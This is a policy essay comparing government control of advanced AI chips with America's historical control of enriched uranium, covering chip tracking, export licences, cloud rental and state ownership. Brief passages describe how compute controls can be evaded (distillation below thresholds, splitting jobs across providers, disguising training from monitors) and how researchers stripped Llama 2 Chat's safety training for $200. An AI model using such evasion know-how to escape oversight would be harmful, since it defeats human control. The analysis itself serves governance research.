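American enrichment plants gave the United States power over other countries' nuclear programmes as long as those countries had no other supplier. Some researchers think advanced computer chips could give governments similar power over AI, and several of them compare the chips directly with uranium.

### What AI compute is

Developers use AI compute, the chips and data centres behind AI, to train models and to run them. To train a model, a developer feeds it huge amounts of text or other data while the chips adjust billions of numbers called weights. The finished model is essentially a file containing those weights. Running the model, called inference, takes far less computing than training it, but a company with millions of users needs many chips to serve them.

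A developer also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Anyone with a copy of data or an algorithm can pass it on, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips in a large building that draws a lot of power. Officials can also count the chips and calculate their total computing power.

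Training runs are usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations they take. Sastry and colleagues assume that Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when they wrote, can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second and manages about 30 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 50,000 of them would need about eleven weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10²⁶ operations as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. He thought that by 2030 the largest run could need tens of millions of such chips and 5,000 megawatts of electricity, about two-thirds of what the three American enrichment plants together could draw.

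Very few firms can make the chips. Nvidia dominates their design, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Belfield argues that this supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, controls various goods with both civilian and weapons uses, each made by between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He is right about today's nuclear suppliers, but American enrichment under the AEC was even more concentrated than chipmaking is now. The US government also cannot give orders to TSMC or ASML as it could to the AEC.

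Chipmaking may not stay concentrated either. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary, predicts that Chinese companies could eventually match the leading chipmakers. It contrasts chips with plutonium and enriched uranium, which it describes as scarce materials that a few countries can withhold. But those materials were scarce mainly because few countries had the plants to make them. By 1985 European and Soviet enrichers had ended the American monopoly on uranium enrichment, and chipmaking may spread in a similar way.

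### Is a chip the uranium or the centrifuge?

The researchers do not all make the same comparison. Sastry and colleagues liken training a model to enriching uranium. Miners and millers turn ore into uranium concentrate, and enrichment plants turn the concentrate into low or highly enriched uranium. In AI, manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models of lower or higher capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and a government could monitor them.

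In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the goal should be to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They compare enriching uranium to making chips rather than to training AI models. They argue that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI model can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects the power of a bomb.

Sastry and colleagues admit in a footnote that their own version of the uranium analogy is inexact. Chips process data during training, so a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

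| In the nuclear industry | Sastry and colleagues, main comparison | Sastry and colleagues, footnote | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unenriched uranium | Chips | Data | |
| Centrifuge | | Chip | |
| Enrichment | Training a model | Training a model | Making chips |
| Enriched uranium | Trained model | Trained model | Chips |

The footnote's comparison to centrifuges is the best physical match, because a chip processes something else without being used up. The natural precedent for treating chips as fuel is the government's ownership of all enriched uranium until 1964, but if chips are more like centrifuges, the better precedent is the enrichment business, which the government kept until 1998. Either way, a government that took over AI compute now would have to buy or seize it from private owners, a problem Congress did not face in 1946.

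### Counting and finding chips

Chips are much easier to account for than reactor fuel, because a reactor uses up its fuel while a chip works until it breaks or its owner replaces it. NUMEC could not say how much uranium was in its scrap and dust, but a data centre's operator can say whether a particular chip is there. Belfield proposes a registry that would track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. He thinks it could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

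But officials would learn less from counting chips than from inspecting uranium. An inspector can sample uranium to measure how enriched it is, which gives a good idea of what it is for. A chip that has helped to train a dangerous model looks the same as one used all year for weather forecasts, so inspectors would need to know how the chips had been used as well as where they were.

Chips also emit no radiation. Sastry and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors rely on radiation to identify material, and that its absence makes chips harder to detect at ports and borders. A smuggler can send chips as ordinary electronics. Still, radiation only helps if somebody checks for it, and the AEC did not check NUMEC's shipments to Israel.

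Sources disagree about how much chip smuggling occurs. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found relatively little, while the AI Frontiers commentary cites reports of Nvidia chips reaching China on a large scale. How much smuggling matters also depends on the buyer. A few thousand smuggled chips would hardly matter to a country building its own giant data centres, but it would be a serious failure if they reached a terrorist group.

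Engineers could make up for the lack of radiation by having chips report their location. A server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses twenty ways to control AI through hardware and considers this one achievable in the near term. He cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such checks to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country it is in.

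A manufacturer could also build chips that stop working, or slow to 1 per cent of normal speed, unless the owner keeps renewing a coded licence. Uranium can't be disabled this way. Such chips would let a government quickly cut off a company that had lost its licence, which is the main practical benefit of holding title to nuclear fuel, without owning or collecting the chips.

Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take between eighteen months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. He also expects other countries to resist a switch controlled by a few chip-producing states. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that letting officials examine computations on the chip would be a security weakness required by law. This objection is strong against monitoring what people compute, but weaker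 against location checks, which reveal much less.

For now, the best evidence comes from data centres. Their power use can reveal a large cluster of chips, though Ansari notes that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested how well it works when an operator tries to disguise the training.

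### Chips have many harmless uses

Regulators can draw a physical line between low and highly enriched uranium, but not between chips for harmless and harmful uses, because the same chips can train a medical model or a model that helps people design pathogens.

One of the main objections in the AI Frontiers commentary is that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. If the AEC had wrongly refused fuel in 1960, it would have delayed a power station or two, but a government that wrongly refused chips could hold back businesses of every kind. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* goes further and calls it "senseless" to limit or deny compute to the domestic economy. This is a good argument against rationing, but it doesn't rule out licences, which Congress required for nuclear fuel even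 though it wanted companies to use the fuel.

Sastry and colleagues would avoid most of the problem by controlling only industrial quantities of the most advanced chips. They estimate that in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 chips overall. The share has surely grown since, but a rule limited to large data centres would still exempt ordinary computers. They admit this could become harder if someone found a practical way to train advanced models on many gaming chips.

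A regulator would still have to decide how much computing is too much. Some laws use the number of operations in a training run, which roughly indicates how capable a model will be. According to Ansari, a developer can easily get around such a limit by training a large model, never releasing it, and using it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold, a process called distillation. Limits on uranium enrichment don't have this weakness, because uranium diluted from 90 per cent to 5 per cent enrichment no longer works in a bomb.

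### Better chips and better algorithms

A country that bought enriched uranium in 1960 could still use it today. Belfield points out that AI chips are hard to stockpile because new ones soon make them uncompetitive. A frontier AI company has to keep buying chips, so a supplier that cuts it off can do real damage within a few years.

But an old chip still works. The company may fall behind its rivals, but it can keep training models as good as last year's, and better ones as its algorithms improve.

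The deepest technical difference between uranium enrichment and AI computing is probably that better algorithms reduce the number of operations that a given AI ability requires. Better chips make each operation cheaper, just as better enrichment machines make each separative work unit cheaper, but those machines don't reduce the number of units that bomb material requires.

Ansari treats the fall in the number of operations needed to train a model as the most widely discussed threat to controls on compute, but gives no yearly rate for it. If the number halved every year, a model that once needed 50,000 chips for eleven weeks would need fewer than 1,600 of the same chips five years later. A government could lower its threshold to keep up, but it would then have to supervise far more companies and universities.

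Developers can also save computing by starting from an existing model. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the original. Other developers get better answers by letting a trained model compute for longer, which a limit on training does not cover.

New methods also make it less necessary to put all the chips in one place. Ansari says start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. He cites research in which large-scale training needed only a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. A developer could also split a job between several cloud companies, which rent out computing, so that none of them sees enough to report. But 10 billion weights is small for a leading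 model, and it is unclear whether training spread across many sites can keep up with the most advanced models.

However, the leading developers keep using more computing power. Ansari estimates that the amount used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months. The most advanced models may therefore still need huge data centres, even as older abilities take less computing power to reproduce. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute mostly delay the spread of an ability rather than prevent it. A delay is useful if governments and companies use the time to prepare defences. Safeguards on uranium can offer more, because the critical mass needed for a bomb does not shrink over time.

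### Models that can be copied

Sastry and colleagues consider the release of model weights a significant limitation of the comparison. Bomb designs are information too, but someone with a good design still has to obtain the uranium. Someone with a copy of the weights can skip training and so needs far fewer chips. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that weights can spread around the world within hours.

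The recipient can also change the model. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 Chat, which it had trained to refuse harmful requests. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed most of this protection with one chip and $200. No check on chip sales would have stopped them. The weights of the largest models can run to terabytes, which Ansari says might make a theft easier to notice, but their size offers no protection once a company has published them.

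A partial answer is that running models on a large scale takes a lot of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend partly on how many chips it has, because each additional chip can run more AI workers. A government that stole a model would still need large data centres to run millions of copies of it to write software or plan military operations, so chip controls could limit how many copies it ran.

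Chip controls would do much less to stop a person who needs only one copy of a model. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a few answers might be enough, and a small computer might supply them. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because a bomb needs kilograms of material, and they can check whether kilograms are missing. There is no equivalent number of chips below which a copied model is harmless.

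Chip controls look most useful against rival states and large companies before a model's weights are leaked or published, and are weakest against small groups afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and propose combining chip controls with better protection of weights and an international ban on publishing those of the most dangerous models.

### What the researchers want governments to do

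Hendrycks and colleagues propose requiring sellers of advanced chips to apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would verify that owners had scrapped obsolete ones. Private companies would own the chips, and the government would control who received them. Despite the slogan about enriched uranium, this arrangement is much closer to the American law of 1964 than to the law it replaced.

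They would be less strict with AI developers. They doubt that officials could keep up with good practice if each developer needed a licence, and would instead make developers partly liable when someone uses their models to cause serious harm. The AEC's experience with NUMEC is a reason for caution about liability, since the company paid for its missing uranium but the government still did not know where it was. Sastry and colleagues argue more generally that prevention is justified when a harm would be too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

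Belfield relies more on international institutions. He explores an agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would set safety standards for advanced AI and check compliance. A "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar members from exporting large quantities of advanced chips to states that did not meet the standards. The agreements for cooperation that Congress required for uranium exports worked similarly.

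In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to monitor and restrict AI chips to be able to halt dangerous AI development everywhere if they decide to. The plan depends heavily on knowing where the chips are. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction if development continues on its present course.

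| | Main controls | Position on a state-run AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | A range of options, including a chip registry, reports on large training runs and limits built into chips | List a joint international project as one option |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Licences for chip sales, tracking, inspections and location checks | Oppose an American project to monopolise advanced AI |
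| Belfield | Government approval of the largest training runs, international inspection and conditional chip exports | Explores a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies |
| Barnett and Scher | International monitoring of chips and, eventually, a halt | Describe an American government project and consider it too dangerous |
| Ansari | Reporting and customer checks at home first, then export controls, then treaty inspection | Makes no such proposal |

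Belfield's partnership comes closest to state ownership. It would bring the largest training runs together at secure sites and might eventually absorb competing projects, but he proposes a joint enterprise for the most advanced work, not government ownership of every advanced chip. Hendrycks and colleagues object to a purely American project mainly because China might attack or sabotage it. That objection would not apply to a government that simply owned chips and leased them to many companies.

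None of these proposals uses the AEC's fuel leases as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and its account of them does not mention the leases either. The IAEA appears especially often in these works, along with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arms control and deterrence. Works on domestic policy mostly draw on reactor safety regulation and nuclear liability law. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the Atomic Energy Act, but as a precedent for keeping AI research secret.

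The closest parallel to the old ownership rule in Hatz's review is the 1946 proposal in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American government study, for a world body to control nuclear raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The Soviet Union rejected a later plan based on the report. A few researchers have revived the idea for AI, and Hatz thinks such history is useful partly because it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She also argues that people can still learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI. But Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, contends that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

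The researchers' preference for international models makes sense because they worry most about rival states and terrorists, while the leases governed American companies and most of the control came from licences. But many AI developers already rent chips from cloud companies, which own the hardware, record how much each customer uses and can cut a customer off. Ansari rates the power to cut customers off as usable now. A government could require cloud companies to use it against customers who break the law, without buying any chips itself. This would not reach developers that own their data centres, and customers could move to a provider in another country.

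## What governments control in AI computing in 2026

Before August 1964 the American government owned both the enriched uranium in private reactors and the plants that had enriched it. In 2026 private companies own most of the advanced AI chips and the data centres that house them. Governments mainly control which chips cross their borders.

### Who pays for the data centres

Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Together that is up to $740 billion. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, but the total is so large because of data centres and chips. Big technology companies had already spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure by July (Morales, 2026, *Big tech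 spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*).

The nuclear programme was small by comparison. In 1970 the AEC put the cost of a new gaseous diffusion plant at $880 million, or roughly $7.5 billion in today's money, which Amazon now spends in under two weeks. In 1963 the AEC's great worry was that it might own three or four billion dollars of reactor fuel by 1980. The four companies together now spend about that much, adjusted for inflation, every two or three weeks.

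The federal government spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence, and matching them would take almost three-quarters of that. It could borrow the money, but no government is close to doing so.

The companies are also straining their own finances. Of the four, only Microsoft brought in more cash from its operations in the third quarter of 2026 than it spent on buildings and equipment. If investors become less willing to fund this spending, some companies may want public guarantees, as private companies hoping to enrich uranium did in 1975, and governments could ask for considerable control in return.

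### A quarter of the price of each chip

An American company doesn't need a federal licence to own AI chips. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report very large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

In late 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia export its H200 chip to vetted Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Trump asked for 50 per cent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump decided on 25.

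The AEC's prices were open to criticism, but it published them, calculated them from separative work and charged every customer the same. The H200 fee, by contrast, came from haggling between two men. The fee's legal basis is also questionable, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200 chips to Chinese firms, according to files a House committee released in November 2026. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. At the speeds Sastry and colleagues assumed, that many chips working together could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a week, though in practice they would be spread among several companies and many buildings.

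Few of the H200 chips approved for export to China had arrived by the summer. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). Deliveries of the AEC's uranium were also slow. By the end of 1965, American users had received less than 8 per cent of what the President had made available. But their reactors weren't ready for the fuel, whereas the Chinese government was holding up the chips.

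If Nvidia charged $30,000 a chip, the full 580,000 would bring the Treasury about $4.4 billion. That is a small sum for the government, but it gives officials a financial reason to approve sales they might otherwise refuse on security grounds. In 2025, after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from weaker chips, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips." The AEC's surveys of NUMEC support his concern, because they mainly protected the government's financial interest.

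### Renting to Chinese companies

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one in Malaysia over the internet. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close that route. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.)

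Under the American rule described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is Chinese.

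The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". Officials calculate this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as about 15,800 units, and about 760 H200s reach the threshold. The limit is strict, because 760 H200s would need roughly fourteen years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

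Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An owner also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived, and owners that were already doing so have ninety days to get one. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers, because the rule counts chips by data centre.

The bureau also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. At the same time it formally withdrew most of the Biden administration's "AI Diffusion Rule", including a category for controlling exports of model weights. The government therefore tightened its controls on chips but dropped a planned control on the models produced with them. The AEC had controlled both the material and the product, since it owned the uranium and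 the plutonium made from it.

### Bills to track chips

The US government cannot be sure where exported chips end up. Under the Chip Security Act, a bill that negotiators were considering including in the annual defence law, the Commerce Department would have to make exporters use some method of detecting diversion. The options include inspections, company statements and signals that reveal a chip's location.

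The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, and it had little to gain from saying so publicly while its lobby was arguing the opposite.

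The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement, and it mentions "periodic" inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand, and that nuclear inspectors would insist on short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. It matters less if the department chooses location signals, which can work every day.

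The bill covers only chips in foreign countries. An American registry of chips at home, like the one Belfield proposes, would need another law.

### Shares in chipmakers and data centres on federal land

The federal government, which once owned the country's nuclear fuel, now holds shares in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In August 2025 it took 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the chipmaker. It has no seat on Intel's board.

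Court papers have since shown that Intel thought it had little choice. A Commerce Department lawyer warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to board documents quoted by Primack (2026) in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*. The same documents record advice that "rejection will have consequences" and that Intel should weigh the benefits of having a friend in the administration.

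Trump has said he also considered taking a stake in Nvidia. Scott Bessent, a member of his cabinet, warned against it, according to *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026). At the market price, this would be a far bigger purchase. Nvidia was worth $5 trillion in October 2025, so a 9.9 per cent stake would have cost about $500 billion.

Owning shares in a chipmaker gives a government little control over chips. The owner of a tenth of Intel can't decide who receives Intel's products, whereas the AEC could refuse uranium to anybody. The shares do give the government an interest in Intel's profits, which is awkward when the same government buys from chipmakers, subsidises them and licenses their exports. Williams (2026) reported in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate committee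 had proposed an oversight board and other limits for the Pentagon's own investments.

Federal land is a more familiar asset. The Department of Energy plans a $100 billion data-centre campus at Paducah, on the site of the old enrichment plant, according to *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026). The site will also have a gas-fired power complex, according to *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (ABC News, 2026). The department promises 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

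At Savannah River, where the AEC made plutonium, the department is negotiating a lease with Amentum, an engineering contractor. The data centre would have 2,000 megawatts of its own generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the power that all three enrichment plants together could draw. At Oak Ridge, the department advertised two sites in 2025 but then decided not to take up the proposals it had asked for, Pounds wrote in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

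Contractors at the old enrichment plants processed government uranium in government buildings, whereas private companies are to fund the new computing sites and lease the land from the government. It can write conditions into those leases, such as a right to inspect the buildings or a share of the computing time, so federal land may be more useful for control than the government's shares in Intel.

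### China licenses imports and exports

China's government controls chip imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that it approved the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. Each company's American allowance is reportedly up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. An H200 going to Shanghai therefore needs permission from both the American and Chinese governments. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and in 2025 it reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only those.

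On 16 October 2026 China also proposed new controls on technology exports. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, although the public had until 15 November to comment.

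China's draft export controls would ban some exports outright, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. These include the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data and of AI agents that serve national defence. The draft also covers methods for designing certain advanced AI chips.

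The United States mostly controls hardware, where it is ahead, and China is starting to control models and know-how as well. China's approach makes sense because its models sell well abroad and its chips are scarce. Its controls on models and know-how resemble the "restricted data" rules of 1946 more than government ownership of uranium.

The Chinese state owns computing on a large scale, mostly through companies. The three big telephone operators, all state-controlled, run many of the country's data centres. Since 2022 the government has steered new data centres towards eight regional hubs under a national plan, and some cities give small AI companies vouchers to help pay for computing. But Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance buy their own chips, so even China's state ownership falls far short of the AEC's, which covered all nuclear fuel in the United States.

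### The AEC's powers and their nearest equivalents

The first two columns of the table describe the AEC before August 1964. "Absent" means that no government has the power over private AI computing in general.

| Power | How the AEC used it | Nearest AI equivalent in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Owned all special nuclear material in the country | Governments own some research computers, and Chinese state companies own data centres | Exists in part in the United States, Britain and China; absent for private chips |
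| Quantity released | Distributed fuel within the President's ceilings | Licences limit how many H200s Chinese companies can buy and import | Exists for trade in the United States and China; absent for American companies at home |
| Price | Set the charge for leased fuel | The American government takes 25 per cent of H200 sales to China, but Nvidia sets the price | Exists in part in the United States |
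| Conditions of use | Licensed every holder for a stated purpose | Export licences restrict who may use chips abroad | Exists in the United States for exports; location checks proposed |
| Recapture in an emergency | Could take back fuel and order reactors to run | China's 2010 mobilisation law allows requisition of private property; American presidents have used a 1950 law to put defence orders first | Exists in China as a general power; no American power specific to chips |
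| Sole supply of a processing service | Ran the only enrichment plants | Several private cloud companies compete, and a private Taiwanese company makes most advanced chips | Absent |
| Purchase of the output | Had to pay for plutonium from private reactors | Governments buy AI services as ordinary customers | Absent |

Most of the powers governments have over AI computing apply at the border. The Atomic Energy Commission's powers were strongest inside the United States, where it could inspect a factory or take fuel back. It relied on foreign governments' promises for uranium abroad. Modern governments focus on the border partly because their main worry is a rival state and partly because their own companies acquired the chips first.

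### Renting from a cloud company

Cloud computing is the most common way to use an AI chip without owning it, and it is much like a fuel lease. The customer pays for time, while the owner keeps title and bears the loss if the chip becomes obsolete.

A company that leased uranium from the AEC took possession of it and could lose it. A cloud customer never has possession of the chip, so the provider can end the rental in seconds without having to collect anything. In this respect, cloud rental gives the owner much better control than the AEC had.

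A cloud provider knows less about what its customers are doing than the AEC did. The AEC could at least weigh the returned uranium and measure how much uranium-235 was left. A provider can often guess from the pattern of use that a customer is training a model, but it usually can't tell what the model is for without looking at data that customers pay it to keep private.

Cloud companies also have different incentives as lessors than the AEC had. Congress told the AEC to refuse material if supplying it would harm national defence, and to follow published rules when it did so. A cloud company makes money by renting out chips, so it loses revenue when it turns a customer away. It may also compete with its customers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all develop AI models, so a smaller developer might reasonably worry about asking one of them for 50,000 chips.

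Competition lets AI developers switch cloud providers, a protection that utilities lacked in 1960, when they could lease nuclear fuel only from the government. It also makes the cloud less effective as a means of public control, because a customer refused by one provider can try another unless the law requires all of them to refuse.

The November rule goes some way towards that for Chinese customers. However, it requires a licence only when someone exports chips or moves or repurposes them abroad, so it does not seem to cover chips that never leave the United States. For those, the government depends on other laws and on what cloud companies choose to do.

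### Public research computers

In public research computing, the US government allocates time on machines it has paid for. The Department of Energy owns Frontier, a $600 million supercomputer at Oak Ridge with nearly 38,000 AMD chips. Scientists apply for time through a programme called INCITE, and reviewers rank the proposals. Researchers who publish their results pay nothing, while companies that want to keep theirs secret pay the full cost.

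The AEC treated nuclear fuel similarly. It could waive charges for fuel used in research, and Congress told it to favour basic research and other work of public value when fuel was short. Frontier's users do not own any of the machine, can take away only their results, and lose access when their allocation runs out.

Since January 2024, the National Science Foundation has run an AI pilot that offers researchers time on public machines and on computers that companies donate. The pilot helps universities that can't afford chips, but it also makes part of the public supply depend on what companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft choose to give.

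Britain's version is the AI Research Resource. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI, cost the government about £225 million, and the University of Bristol runs it. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about a hundredth of the number the American government has approved for sale to China. On the assumptions used for the H100, the whole machine would need almost two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, even if it did nothing else.

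The European Union has a larger plan to build "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Stan describes the €30 billion programme as mostly unfunded. Even if fully funded, it would amount to less than three weeks of spending by the four American companies.

Public computers therefore show that a government can lease out chips competently and fairly, but not that it can control AI by doing so, because a developer who dislikes the terms can get far more chips elsewhere. The AEC's allocation decisions mattered because there was no other source of nuclear fuel.

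The division between public and private computers is also becoming less clear. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD for two more computers at Oak Ridge. The department would host them, private partners would supply the machines and capital, and both sides would share the computing time. A government short of money can get chips this way, but it gives up some control over how they are used.

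### Should a government own frontier chips?

Congress could go further and give the government title to all the most advanced chips, which companies would then lease. None of the proposals described so far recommends this, so most of the case for it is inference from the nuclear record.

The best argument for government ownership of chips is that a government could stop a dangerous project quickly by ending its lease, without first arguing about property. It would also know from its leases where each chip was supposed to be. It could lease to universities and small companies on the same terms as to Microsoft, as the AEC leased uranium to any licensed company. These would be advantages for those who, like Barnett and Scher, want governments to be able to halt AI development altogether.

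But a licence with reporting duties and a remote cut-off could provide nearly all of them. The AEC's experience at Apollo suggests that a government that owns material without inspecting it may know less about it than a regulator that carries out inspections. The argument about access supports public ownership of only some chips.

Unlike in 1946, if Congress took ownership of AI chips, it would have to pay the owners of hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Taking only legal title and leaving the chips where they are would probably not avoid this cost, because in 2015 the Supreme Court held that a federal programme that took title to part of raisin growers' crops owed them compensation. A president probably could not take the chips without Congress, since the Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills without its authority in 1952. The government could limit the cost by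 taking title only to chips made after a certain date, but it would then have to buy every new chip.

Chips are much worse assets to lease than uranium because they lose value so quickly. A $30,000 chip that is worthless after five years loses $6,000 of value a year, and interest on its average value, at the Atomic Energy Commission's rate of 4.75 per cent, adds about $700. Rent on the commission's model would cover the interest but include no charge for wear or obsolescence, so it would recover only about a tenth of the yearly cost.

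| Yearly cost of $500 billion of chips, with a five-year life | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Loss of value | 100 |
| Interest at 4.75 per cent on an average value of $250 billion | 12 |
| Total the government would need to charge | 112 |
| Financing at a private company's 12 per cent, instead of 4.75 per cent | 30 |

As the last line shows, a government that passed on its own low borrowing rate would save the companies about $18 billion a year, a subsidy few voters would notice. Utilities got the same kind of help with their fuel. A better chip could also arrive early and leave the government with $500 billion of equipment that nobody wanted to rent. Uranium prices fell by nearly a third between 1956 and 1963, and chips would probably lose more of their value over the same length of time.

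AI Frontiers and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* object to rationing chips, but a government could own chips without rationing them. The history of the enrichment plants suggests that ownership could still harm innovation, though more slowly. Their single public owner kept running diffusion plants until Urenco's centrifuges had overtaken them, and a public owner of chips would likewise have to guess which designs to buy. Cheap leases could also make developers careless, much as cheap uranium made steel fuel tubes look almost as good as Zircaloy ones. Leasing fuel did help a young industry start, but companies that plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in a single year hardly need such help.

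The most serious objection is the concentration of power. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about China's reaction to an American monopoly on advanced AI, but the danger at home is at least as great. Officials who could withhold chips could ruin any AI company, or favour one whose owners supported them. The Intel papers suggest how such officials might behave, since the Commerce Department obtained a tenth of that company with much less leverage than control of its machines would provide. CBS News also reports that critics worry about conflicts of interest in the government's existing shareholdings.

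Although a handful of companies already have too much power over AI, state ownership would replace several owners of the chips with one that also commands the army and the police. Congress constrained the AEC with a five-member commission, equal prices and a joint committee with a right to know everything. A state chip monopoly would need safeguards at least that strong, and the current arrangements for H200 fees and Intel shares are much weaker.

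The US government's ownership of uranium applied only within the country, and government ownership of chips presumably would too. Companies that didn't want to lease chips from the government could build data centres abroad, and the November rule exempts American companies from the new licences for Malaysia and the four other added countries. If Washington ended that exemption, American companies could neither own chips at home nor take them abroad, while foreign competitors would be free to do both.

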